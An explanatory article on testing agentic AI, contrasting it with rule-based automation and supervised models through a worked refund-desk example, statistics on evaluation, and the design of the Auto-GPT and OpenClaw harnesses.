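# How Agentic AI Differs from Rule-Based Automation and Supervised Models, and What That Means for Testing

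## Rule-based automation and supervised models, and how each is tested

In an agentic AI system, a language model works toward a goal over many steps. The model chooses an action, the surrounding code carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing the next one. Two older kinds of software do much of the same office work. Rule-based automation, such as a script that processes invoices, follows steps and conditions that people wrote in advance. A supervised model, such as a spam filter, learns from labelled examples and gives one prediction for each input.

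Testing any of these systems means running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether it behaved correctly. Engineers developed the standard methods for rule-based programs, and machine-learning researchers developed a separate, largely statistical method for predictive models. Both depend on assumptions about the system under test. These assumptions hold well enough for the older systems that practitioners often leave them unstated, but several hold less well for agents. A refund desk at an online shop can illustrate them because it is small enough to build both as a rule-based program and as a supervised model.

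### The refund desk as a set of rules

The shop's policy is to refund unopened goods that the customer returns within 30 days of delivery and refuse all other returns. This policy is the specification, a statement of what the system must and must not do. A programmer can write it as a single condition, `days ≤ 30 and unopened`, with two outcomes.

Many firms would build the desk with robotic process automation (RPA), in which a software robot repeats the steps a clerk used to take on screen, such as opening the order, reading the delivery date, and ticking the refund box. *Robotic Process Automation Using Process Mining* (2022), a literature review, describes RPA tools as running conditional statements on structured data, through the screen or direct connections to other programs. Developers pick a routine task, program the robot, test it for errors, put it to work, and then monitor and maintain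 it.

Six tests exercise the refund rule well. Each cell gives the result that the policy requires.

| Days since delivery | Unopened | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | refund | refuse |
| 30 | refund | refuse |
| 31 | refuse | refuse |

The choice of days comes from boundary value analysis. Programmers make many of their mistakes at the edge of a range, so testers focus on the edge and its neighbours rather than on values like day 12. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, describes two versions of the technique. The shorter version tests the boundary and the first value beyond it, here days 30 and 31. The longer version also tests the value just inside the boundary, day 29. The extra test catches the mistake of typing `days = 30` instead of `days ≤ 30`. With that mistake, the program still refunds on day 30 and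 refuses on day 31, so both of the shorter version's tests pass, but the test at day 29 fails because the program refuses a refund it should give.

The column for opened goods also catches errors. If a programmer forgets to check the packaging, the code passes all three unopened tests and fails only for an opened box on day 29 or 30. Even the least promising test, an opened box on day 31, catches code that refunds when both conditions are false as well as when both are true. That code passes the other five tests.

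The expected results in the table are the oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct. In this example, anyone who can read the policy can fill them in. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the accepted knowledge of software engineering, also covers harder cases, in which a person has to judge or the verdict is inconclusive. The quality of an oracle also depends on the specification behind it. The refund policy doesn't say whether the delivery day counts as day zero or day one. A tester who misreads it the same way as the programmer will write six tests that all pass on a faulty program. For this reason, ISTQB lists ambiguities and omissions in requirements among the defects that people find more easily or cheaply by reading documents than by running code.

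Testers also measure coverage, the share of code, branches or situations that a set of tests exercises. The refund rule has two branches, refund and refuse, so two tests (unopened goods on days 30 and 31) reach 100% branch coverage. Both tests pass on the program with `days = 30` and on the program that ignores packaging. Full branch coverage guarantees that every branch ran at least once, but not that the program is correct. ISTQB also warns that tests derived from the code may miss a requirement that the programmer never implemented.

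Covering situations instead of code is also difficult, because the number of combinations grows quickly. A decision table lists every combination of conditions with the action that should follow. Two yes-or-no conditions give four combinations, and ten give 1,024. Real policies gain conditions over time. Suppose the shop adds a rule that faulty goods are refundable for 60 days, opened or not, and a year later adds another that clearance goods are never refundable. Each rule is clear on its own, but a faulty clearance kettle returned on day 10 falls under both, and whether it is refunded depends on which condition the programmer happened to check first. Filling in the whole table would expose the contradiction, but with a thousand combinations a team usually tests only a selection, which may miss the risky ones.

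Each of these tests runs one small piece of code in isolation, which makes it a unit test. An integration test checks that the pieces work together. For example, it can check that the order database supplies the delivery date in the form the rule expects, and that the payment service receives exactly one refund. A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check whether the change broke something that worked. If the shop rewrites the rule for faulty goods, rerunning the original six tests shows whether ordinary returns are still handled as before. The same input to unchanged logic should give the same output, so a new failure suggests that the change caused it.

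Older software was never perfectly repeatable, though. *SWEBOK v4* notes that a program can respond differently to the same input, depending on its internal state or surroundings. For example, if two refund requests for one order arrive at the same instant, both processes may read "not yet refunded" and both pay. Engineers call this a race. It may appear once in many thousands of runs, so they run load tests to provoke it. Testers also checked sequences of steps. A refund passes from requested to approved to paid, and state transition testing exercises the moves between those states. In the strictest version in the ISTQB syllabus, the tester also attempts forbidden moves, such as paying a refund a second time. The syllabus treats this version as the minimum for safety-critical software. State transition testing requires somebody to define the states and moves beforehand.

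RPA also depends on screens that other people control. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experimental comparison of RPA with autonomous agents in healthcare, draws on earlier research in which RPA lowered the error rate on routine tasks but needed frequent reconfiguration when web page layouts changed. A robot that has passed every test can fail a month later because a delivery company moved a button on its website.

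*SWEBOK v4* repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. Still, six tests of the refund rule are good evidence about how it handles every possible return. The tester divides the inputs into regions that the program should treat alike and tests one value from each, a technique ISTQB calls equivalence partitioning. Anyone who can read the code can confirm that returns on day 12 and day 20 go through the same comparison, but nobody can check a supervised model's regions by reading its code.

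### The refund desk as a supervised model

The 30-day rule doesn't help when a customer claims that the goods arrived broken. Some of these claims are lies, and no one can write down a condition that separates them from the rest. So the shop's developers collect past claims that an investigator has labeled "fraudulent" or "honest". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible. The trained model then predicts the label of a new claim.

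Happy Returns, a logistics company that processes returns for clothing brands, runs a system of roughly this kind. According to CBS News' *Retailers fight return fraud with artificial intelligence*, the system gives every return a risk score. The score rises if the email or street address was involved in an earlier fraud, or if the customer starts the return too soon after delivery to have opened the box. High-scoring items get a second, closer inspection.

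Such a model learns the line between "fraudulent" and "honest" from data rather than from a programmer's rule. It can classify two claims differently because they differ by a day, or by a word in the customer's complaint, so a correct prediction for one claim does not show that the model will be right about similar claims. Testers therefore measure how often the model is right over many claims. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022) defines this as a separate level of testing, which checks whether the model meets set performance criteria.

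The usual procedure is the holdout method, which Raschka (2018) describes in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*. Developers split the labelled claims at random, typically two thirds for training and one third for testing. They train the model on the first set, then have it predict labels for the held-out test set and compare its predictions with the true labels. They keep the two sets separate because a model can memorise its training claims and score well on them without learning anything that applies to new ones. Raschka adds that developers should use the test set only once. If a team tries twenty models and keeps the one with the best test score, it has begun to fit its choice to the test set, and that score will overstate how well the model performs on new claims.

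Suppose the test set holds 1,000 claims and the model labels 960 of them correctly. Its measured accuracy is 96%. Another 1,000 claims would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different. The calculation treats each prediction as a toss of a weighted coin that lands "correct" with some fixed, unknown probability. If *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of test cases, the 95% interval is approximately

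*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

With *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 1,000, the fraction under the root is 0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.0000384. Its square root is about 0.0062, and 1.96 times that is 0.012. The interval is therefore 96% plus or minus 1.2 points, or 94.8% to 97.2%. If the team repeated the test many times with new claims, about 95% of the intervals it computed would contain the model's true accuracy.

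Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many labelled claims. The formula also breaks down for small test sets. A model that gets 48 of 50 claims right has the same 96% accuracy, but the formula gives an interval from 90.6% to 101.4%, which extends past the maximum possible accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation below a few hundred cases and describes alternatives, including the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 48 out of 50, this interval runs from 86.3% to 99.5%. For 960 out of 1,000, it runs from 94.6% to 97.1%, nearly the same as the simple formula gives. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) calculates that even a classifier with no errors needs 58 test cases before the lower end of its 95% interval reaches 95%.

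How good 96% accuracy is depends on how common fraud is. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* cites an industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent, while CBS News gives "as many as one in nine", or 11%. If damage claims are fraudulent at similar rates, a program that called every claim honest would be right 86% of the time by the first estimate and 89% by the second. Accuracy also counts missed frauds and false accusations as the same kind of error. In a test set with 140 fraudulent claims, the model would score 96% whether its 40 mistakes were all frauds it missed, meaning it caught 100 of the 140, or all honest customers it accused. In the first case, the catch rate of 71% is based on only 140 claims, so its margin of error is about 7.5 points either way.

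The labels may also be unreliable. Happy Returns flags about 1% of returns, and investigators confirm fraud in roughly 13.5% of those. That is about 135 confirmed frauds per 100,000 returns, whereas "one in nine" would mean about 11,000. Different definitions of fraud may explain part of the gap. But if a shop records every uninvestigated return as honest, some frauds will be mislabelled in both its training data and its test set. When the model correctly flags a fraud that no investigator noticed, the test will count it as a mistake.

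### What the estimate assumes

The 1.2 points account only for chance in which claims ended up in the test set. The calculation assumes that the test claims resemble those the model will receive in use, that the claims are independent of one another, and that a prediction does not alter the next input.

Claims that come in batches are not independent. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) describes coordinated groups, some of which file claims on behalf of shoppers for a share of the refund. Claims from one such group share wording and methods, so a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. In an extreme case, the 1,000 claims would come in batches of ten, and the model would get each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The test set would then hold only 100 independent results, and the interval around the same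 96% accuracy would be 3.8 points either way, not the 1.2 that the printed formula would still give.

A system's predictions sometimes change the data it receives over the following months. When Happy Returns confirms a fraud, it flags the customer's email and street address, and the flag can raise the score of that customer's next return. The held-out test still works reasonably well because its claims are fixed records. The model's prediction for claim 17 does not change claim 18, so testers can score the claims in any order, or all at once, and get the same count.

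The most familiar problem comes from assuming that test inputs resemble the inputs a system receives in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and refund fraud is a clear example. For years a photograph of torn sheets was decent evidence of torn sheets, because faking one took skill or required cutting real sheets. Image generators have made such photographs easy to fake. Modern Retail reports that a shopper sent the bedding company Boll & Branch pictures of a rip that did not look like fraying cotton, one of which carried an AI watermark. Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026) retells a BBC story about a British ceramics studio that received photographs of a broken mug whose fragments did not add up to a whole one. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms*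 (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records the same scheme at larger marketplaces.

It is harder to establish how common these claims are. Retail Gazette's statement that they are now the fastest-growing form of return abuse comes from Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention, and the merchants' stories cover only fakes that somebody caught. But even a modest number would make the shop's accuracy estimate wrong. Suppose the model remains 96% accurate on ordinary claims but is right about only 40% of claims with generated photographs. If those make up a tenth of all claims, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40%, or 90.4%, which is well below the bottom of the interval even though the model hasn't changed.

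Rerunning the old test will not reveal the drop, because the held-out claims date from before the change and the model will score 96% on them again. The team has to label recent claims and test the model on those, and by then the refunds have gone out. Some merchants have changed the evidence they require instead of improving the model. Boll & Branch asked its customer to show the damage on a video call and heard nothing more. Hannah Marriott of Cardiff Business School, quoted by Infobae, suggests going back to requiring customers to return the goods before paying refunds.

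### Language models, and the assumptions so far

Developers train a language model to continue text. The training text is split into tokens, small pieces often shorter than a word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each token that actually came next more probable. Further training raises the probability of answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Given any text, the finished model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The parcel arrived", it might give 30% to "late", 20% to "damaged" and smaller shares to thousands of others. Ordinary code then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce flat, repetitive text, and it rules out getting several different attempts at one problem. With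 sampling, two runs on identical input can diverge at any token, and the text that follows depends on which token was drawn.

An agent runs such a model in a loop, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what separates an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Commercial products already mix the categories. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established RPA and workflow platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or route a message to the right employee. These processes typically run unattended, and no person inspects the intermediate results unless the builder has added a checkpoint. A team that tests such a product with the older methods relies on the assumptions below.

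| Testing method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Boundary and decision-table tests | Testers can list the relevant conditions in advance, and the system treats all cases in a region alike |
| Unit test | A piece behaves in the whole system as it does alone |
| Integration test | The connected systems behave in use as they did in the test |
| Regression test | Without a relevant change, the same input gives the same output |
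| Coverage | The code or the state diagram contains the paths that the system can take |
| Held-out test set | Labels are correct, future cases resemble the test cases, cases are independent, and a prediction does not alter the next input |

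## How an agent built on a language model works

A language model on its own can only produce text. It can write "your refund is on its way", but it cannot open the order database or move money. To build a refund agent, developers surround the model with ordinary code called the harness, which supplies the model's input, runs tools, stores memory and enforces limits. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as a database query or a payment, and the harness carries them out.

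### The loop

Most agents run some version of this loop:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
repeat up to max_turns times:
    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    for each call in output:
        if call is valid and permitted:  result = run(call)
        else:                            result = error message
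        add result to history
return "stopped at turn limit"
```

Each pass through the loop is one turn. The harness sends the whole history to the model, which continues it token by token, as it would any other text. If the continuation contains a tool call, the harness parses out the tool's name and arguments and runs an ordinary function with those arguments. The harness then adds whatever the function returns, even an error message, to the history for the next turn.

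The model keeps nothing between turns. It can use an order's delivery date in turn four only because the harness stored the date in turn one and has resent it every turn since. If the harness drops the date to save space, the model continues from whatever text is left.

The loop ends when the model produces an output without a tool call or when the run reaches its turn limit. The harness treats an output without a tool call as a sign that the work is finished, but these lines don't check that it is. Real harnesses add other stopping conditions, such as a time limit or a cancel button.

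The error branch is easy to leave out. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of how developers test harnesses, includes a short Python example of one turn. The code looks up the tool by name, decodes the arguments and runs the function, with nothing to handle a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It is only an illustration, but a real harness written that way would crash the first time the model misspelled a tool's name.

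Many agents also have the model write reasoning before each action. This pattern comes from ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes a thought, then an action, and then receives an observation. The thought is also added to the history, so it affects the probabilities of everything the model writes afterwards.

### One refund in five turns

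Suppose a customer writes to the shop on 1 December: "The kettle from order 5127 leaks. I'd like my money back." The harness puts this message into the history with the developers' instructions, the date (which the model would otherwise lack) and descriptions of three tools: `get_order`, `search_policy` and `issue_refund`.

In the first turn, the model writes that it needs the order details and outputs this call:

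```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "5127"}}
```

The harness queries the database and adds the result to the history: `item: kettle, price: 34.00, delivered: 19 October, clearance: no`.

The model's second output is `search_policy("faulty goods")`. The search returns two sentences from the shop's policy: "Faulty goods are refundable for 60 days, opened or not. Clearance goods are never refundable."

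In the third turn the model writes, "Delivered 43 days ago, within 60 days, not clearance," and calls `issue_refund("5127", 34.00)`. The payment service rejects the request with `error: amount exceeds payment of 30.60`. The customer had used a 10% voucher, which was not in the order record.

In turn four, with the error in its input, the model repeats the call with 30.60. The service returns `status: refunded`. The model's fifth output contains no tool call, only a message: "I've refunded £30.60 to your card. Sorry about the kettle." The harness sends the message to the customer and stops.

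The run's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, calls and results. No programmer wrote a rule for vouchers. The run recovered because the payment service returned an error that contained the right amount. If the service had paid £34.00 instead, the same model output would have cost the shop £3.40, and the tone of the closing message would not have revealed the mistake.

### Auto-GPT in 2023

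Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It was one of the first programs to let the public run GPT-4 in such a loop. In the early README, the developers called Auto-GPT an experiment but also wrote that it "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth".

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The harness put these in a prompt with a list of about twenty commands, which let the model search Google, read web pages, write and delete files, run Python programs, start other agents and post a tweet. The last command, `task_complete`, ended the run.

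The prompt required the model to answer every turn in JSON, a text format for structured data, with fields for its thoughts, reasoning, plan, self-criticism and next command. The plan was the model's own to-do list. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) gives an example from a simulated household where the agent had to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. The model planned to take the soap, clean it and put it back, and its command was `take soapbar 1 from countertop 1`. The model wrote a new plan each turn, and the format did not require it to follow the old one. In several of the printed turns, it entered "N/A" for self-criticism.

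BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima shared in 2023, kept its task list outside the model's answers. *What is BabyAGI?* (Belcic and Stryker) describes a loop that creates tasks, carries them out and reorders the remaining ones, using a database to store earlier results and retrieve the relevant ones. But Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses. Other developers later built versions that could act.

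Auto-GPT had short-term and long-term memory. Its prompt told the model that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should immediately save important information to files. According to an early README, users could choose one of three storage systems for long-term memory, or none.

By default, AutoGPT paused after every action until the user typed "NEXT COMMAND". Starting it with `--continuous` removed this pause. The developers advised against this mode because the program might run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorise. A later user guide repeats the warning and describes some protections in the harness. Users could cap the number of continuous turns and disable commands by name, and the agent could reach files only in its workspace folder unless somebody changed that setting.

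### How Auto-GPT failed

The short memory helps explain why Auto-GPT went in circles. If the instructions take up 1,500 words and each turn adds 400, the 4,000-word memory is nearly full after six turns, and the harness has to leave something out. If it leaves out a failed search, the model may well run the same search again, because nothing in its input shows that it has already tried.

Loops were expensive. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input at the time, according to TechTarget. Four thousand words are about 5,300 tokens, so a full prompt cost around 16 cents before the model had written anything. An agent stuck for 100 turns would cost at least $16. According to the README, a full day's development cost as much as $20.

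TechTarget also describes an agent that sets out to research waterproof shoes and ends up researching only shoelaces. The agent probably still had its goal, since the version that Yang and colleagues tested repeated the goal and instructions at every step. An agent can drift anyway because each new output also depends on the last few turns. If those turns are about shoelaces, more text about shoelaces becomes likely.

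Yang and colleagues ran the first careful test of how often Auto-GPT succeeded, using two simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent had to search a catalogue of more than a million Amazon items and buy one that matched a written request. In ALFWorld, it moved through a text version of a house and did chores. The baselines were imitation-learning models, which learn from recorded demonstrations to predict the next action and are therefore closely related to the supervised fraud model.

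With GPT-4, Auto-GPT bought the right product in 12 of 50 shopping tasks, or 24%, against 22.7% for the best baseline. The paper reports this as a win for the agent, but 50 tasks are too few to support that, since the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 13% to 38%. The household result is much stronger. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 solved 65 of 134 games, against 41 for the best baseline, even though it had fewer steps available.

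The success rate also does not distinguish between buying the wrong item and buying nothing, which are very different failures for a customer. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 made a purchase in 34 of the 50 shopping tasks, so it bought the wrong item 22 times and bought nothing 16 times. In the household games, the agent using Anthropic's Claude completed 79% of the games by the paper's count, but only about a tenth of these were correct. The baseline could not make this mistake because a reward from the game determined when its task was complete.

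In one printed turn, an agent using GPT-3.5 entered a small loop. Its task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and the researchers' harness kept inserting a suggestion to go to shelf 2. The agent had just gone there, and the environment had returned "Nothing happens." The model chose shelf 2 again, and its stated reason was to make sure it hadn't missed anything. Without the suggestion, the same model had moved on to shelf 3.

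*AutoGen* (2023) reports difficulty getting Auto-GPT to follow the rules of a set of web-browsing tasks at all. This evidence is weaker because the paper mentions the difficulty only briefly and is promoting its own competing framework.

### What had changed by late 2026

Auto-GPT depended on the model following an instruction to answer in JSON, and much of its code parsed the answers. Vicuna, a smaller open model, scored zero in the shopping test because it could not produce the format. Developers now train models to use tools, and the companies that host them return tool calls through an interface that separates them from ordinary text.

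OpenClaw is a good example of a current agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram, and sends them to an outside model the user chooses. According to Xiong and colleagues, it gained 3.2 million monthly users within five months. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls its core a "ReAct loop", in which the model either replies or requests a tool, as in the loop described at the start of this section.

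Most of the growth has been in the harness, the code around the model. Xiong and colleagues put OpenClaw's harness at more than 196,000 lines. They divide a harness's work into five functions, and the *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation has examples of each.

| Part of the harness | What it does in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Context and memory | Assembles the prompt from base instructions, skills and startup files; saves the transcript; condenses old history when space runs short |
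| Tool interface | Checks arguments against the tool's declared format; limits the size of results |
| Guardrails | Lets added code inspect a tool call and block it before it runs |
| Orchestration | Runs one turn at a time per session; handles timeouts and retries; decides when a run is over |
| Execution environment | Prepares a folder for the agent's work, inside a sandbox (an isolated area) if the user sets one up |

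Some of this code exists because trained models still make mistakes with tools. A model sometimes writes a complete tool call as ordinary text, which has no effect. OpenClaw can then prompt the model once for a proper call, and if the model writes text again, the user sees a failure instead of a false report of success. Argument checks can also introduce errors. If an order number is the text "00123", converting it to a number drops the zeros, and the tool looks up a different order. OpenClaw keeps such a value as text when the tool accepts text.

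Retries need the most care. Suppose `issue_refund` times out, so the money may or may not have left the account, and the model's next call is malformed. OpenClaw can continue after a malformed call, but not if an earlier failed tool may already have had an effect. Without this rule, a run that started over could pay the refund twice.

Tasks have also become longer. Yang and colleagues allowed Auto-GPT 20 steps in the shop and 35 in the house. OpenClaw supports scheduled jobs, background commands and helper agents, and it can keep working after condensing its own history. Late in a long run, the model's input therefore includes a summary of earlier events, and a mistake in that summary affects every later turn.

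### Why testers have to test the combination

A second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that testing the model once, testing the harness once and combining the two results may not work. They changed Auto-GPT's harness so that each prompt included a suggested next action from the imitation-learning model. The table gives success rates with and without one such suggestion.

| Model | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with suggestion | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with suggestion |
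|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 30% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 24% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

In the shop, the suggestions helped all three models. In the house, where the imitation-learning model often repeated one action until it ran out of steps, they hurt GPT-3.5, whose solved games fell from ten to four. Most of these differences, including that drop, are small enough to be chance. But the shelf 2 episode shows how the suggestions could do harm, and GPT-4 often rejected bad suggestions of the same kind. The new harness code seems to have helped or hurt depending on both the model and the environment. A unit test of that code would have passed in every case, because the code inserted the suggestions correctly.

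An agent's performance also depends on its prompt and harness. Yang and colleagues found that Auto-GPT performed poorly when the prompt only described the tools, and much better when it also included one to three examples of how to use them. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which changing only the harness substantially improved an agent's performance.

A change to any of these parts could have changed the outcome of the kettle refund. A different model might have miscounted the 43 days. Without today's date in the prompt, the model would have had to guess the date. If the harness had trimmed the policy text after turn two, the model might have applied the ordinary 30-day rule. If `get_order` had returned the amount paid, the voucher error would not have occurred. With a less strict payment service in the environment, the shop would have overpaid.

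Developers can still test the parts separately, and often should do so more. Across the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, existing tests ran on average less than half of the harness code that depends on model output. But a success rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt, harness, tools and environment that produced it. To make the figure useful later, a tester has to record the version of each, including the data in the order database at the time.

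Even that list is hard to determine for OpenClaw. Users choose the model and install skills, which are folders of written instructions for particular tasks. They can also add plugins that switch the model, add text to the prompt or remove tools before a run begins. Two people with the same release of OpenClaw may therefore have agents that behave quite differently, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

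## Which properties make a system agentic

Vendors use the word "agent" for scripted bots, chatbots and programs like OpenClaw. These products need different tests, so a tester has to go by what the product does rather than what it is called. The four properties that matter most are goal orientation, autonomy, adaptivity and tool use. A product can have some of them without the others, and each comes in degrees.

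### A test for each property

A system is goal-oriented if it picks actions that bring it closer to an outcome. A tester can check this by asking the product for an outcome, without giving a procedure, when half the work is already done. Suppose a shop has paid a refund but hasn't sent the confirmation email, and someone asks the product to "sort out the refund for order 5127". A goal-oriented system sends the email and stops, while a system that only follows steps starts at the first one and either pays again or halts when the payment service rejects the request.

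For testing purposes, a system is autonomous if it picks its own next step and takes it without a person's approval. A tester can check the first condition by asking the vendor for a diagram of every sequence of steps the product can take. If a complete diagram exists, people chose the steps. The tester can check the second by counting how many actions take effect between one human approval and the next. For Auto-GPT, that count could be low or high, depending on whether the user had turned off the approval pause.

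An adaptive system changes its later steps in response to what it finds. A tester can check this by causing a recoverable error partway through a run. In the kettle refund, the payment service rejected £34.00 and returned the correct amount, and the agent tried again with £30.60. A script could do the same only if a programmer had foreseen that error. The tester can then repeat the fault the next day. If the product avoids the error because of the previous day's run, it has also learned, which is a stronger property than adapting within one run.

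Tool use means that the system reads or changes something outside its own text. A tester can compare the shop's records before and after a run to find changes that no person made. The tester can then review the list of tools, since a tool that reads orders carries less risk than one that pays money. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a new tool extends a system's reach only if it makes a new outcome possible for the task at hand. A second way to look up orders would not extend the refund agent's reach, but `issue_refund` does because it lets the agent spend the shop's money.

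None of these tests measures how well the product works. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (the degree to which an agent acts without its user) from capability (its performance on benchmarks). Auto-GPT, for example, chose its own steps but failed most of its shopping tasks.

### Where the definitions disagree

Researchers were arguing about what "agent" means long before language models. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions. One, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as perceiving and output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

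Franklin and Graesser's own definition is stricter. It defines an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects by its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A thermostat does qualify, since it heats the room and then senses the warmer room. They accepted that result as a consequence of a broad definition.

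Their feedback condition also shows a limit of held-out test sets. A tester can score the fraud model using only stored claims, but can't use stored inputs in the same way to test an agent, because the agent's own actions help produce its inputs.

A later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook is stricter about autonomy. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes its view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By this standard, a thermostat has almost no autonomy, because an engineer fixed its response to every temperature. The textbook adds that a rational agent should learn, whereas Franklin and Graesser list learning as optional. The disagreement persists in the 21 papers reviewed in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026),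 which lists 13 of them as treating learning as an attribute of agentic AI.

Language-model agents are hard to place in this dispute. The refund agent's knowledge of English, vouchers and arithmetic came from training, and the model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so by that measure it learns nothing on the job. But it did get the figure of £30.60 from an error message, which is clearly a percept. For testing, how the dispute is settled matters less than whether the information carries over to the next run, because carry-over can make earlier test results out of date.

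Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed for a particular measurable objective
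- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future

They treat autonomy as a separate idea, closest to directness of impact, and give factory robots as an example of autonomy without agency. The robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. The same robots would lack autonomy by Russell and Norvig's test, because they rely almost entirely on knowledge their designers built in. A vendor who advertises an "autonomous" product could therefore mean that it runs without an operator or that it depends little on built-in knowledge.

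*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an OpenAI white paper, also treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. Its components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, and execution without supervision. According to the paper, no clear line separates agents from a model like GPT-4. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* (Bent, 2025) instead proposes minimum requirements for calling a system an "agent", with a spectrum above them.

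*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) provides the most detailed scales. It grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality, and applies the grades to four examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
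| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The systems' ranking changes from column to column. The car acts with the least supervision and the most effect, but ChatGPT-3.5 handles a wider range of tasks. A single "agent score" would hide these differences. The grades also depend on the setup. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools or memory, or deploying a system in a new way, can change its profile even when the underlying model stays the same.

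The efficacy scale combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in (simulated, mediated by people, or physical). A thermostat has minor effects in a physical environment, so it scores 3, the same as Claude with tools. That result is odd, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics that need refinement. Payments are a more serious problem for anyone testing office software. When the refund agent sends £30.60, nothing is simulated, no person mediates the action, and no physical object moves, so the payment fits none of the three environments well. Because the money may still be hard to get back, a tester should ask directly whether each action can be undone.

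Some definitions exclude the thermostat for a different reason. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes a scheme by Bommarito and colleagues in which goal, perception and action are enough for "minimal agency". A full agentic system must also repeat its cycle, adapt, and have a defined stopping condition. A thermostat repeats its cycle but has no stopping condition.

### Workflows and agents

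Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents in a way that testers can apply more easily. In a workflow, prewritten code determines when to call the language model and its tools, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems". One of its workflow examples sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, then sends each to its own process. One of its agent examples is customer support that looks up orders and issues refunds.

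The refund desk would work as either a workflow or an agent. In the workflow version, code prompts the model to extract the order number and complaint type from the customer's message. The code then looks up the order, applies the 60-day rule, requests the payment and prompts the model to write a reply. If the payment service rejects the £34.00 refund for the kettle, the code follows the branch written for failed payments, which probably passes the case to a clerk. The customer waits longer than with the agent, but a tester can diagram the whole system on one page and test every branch, and customer messages can't add new branches.

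Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works and says a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications. It suggests agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict the number of steps, but warns that agents cost more and their errors can compound.

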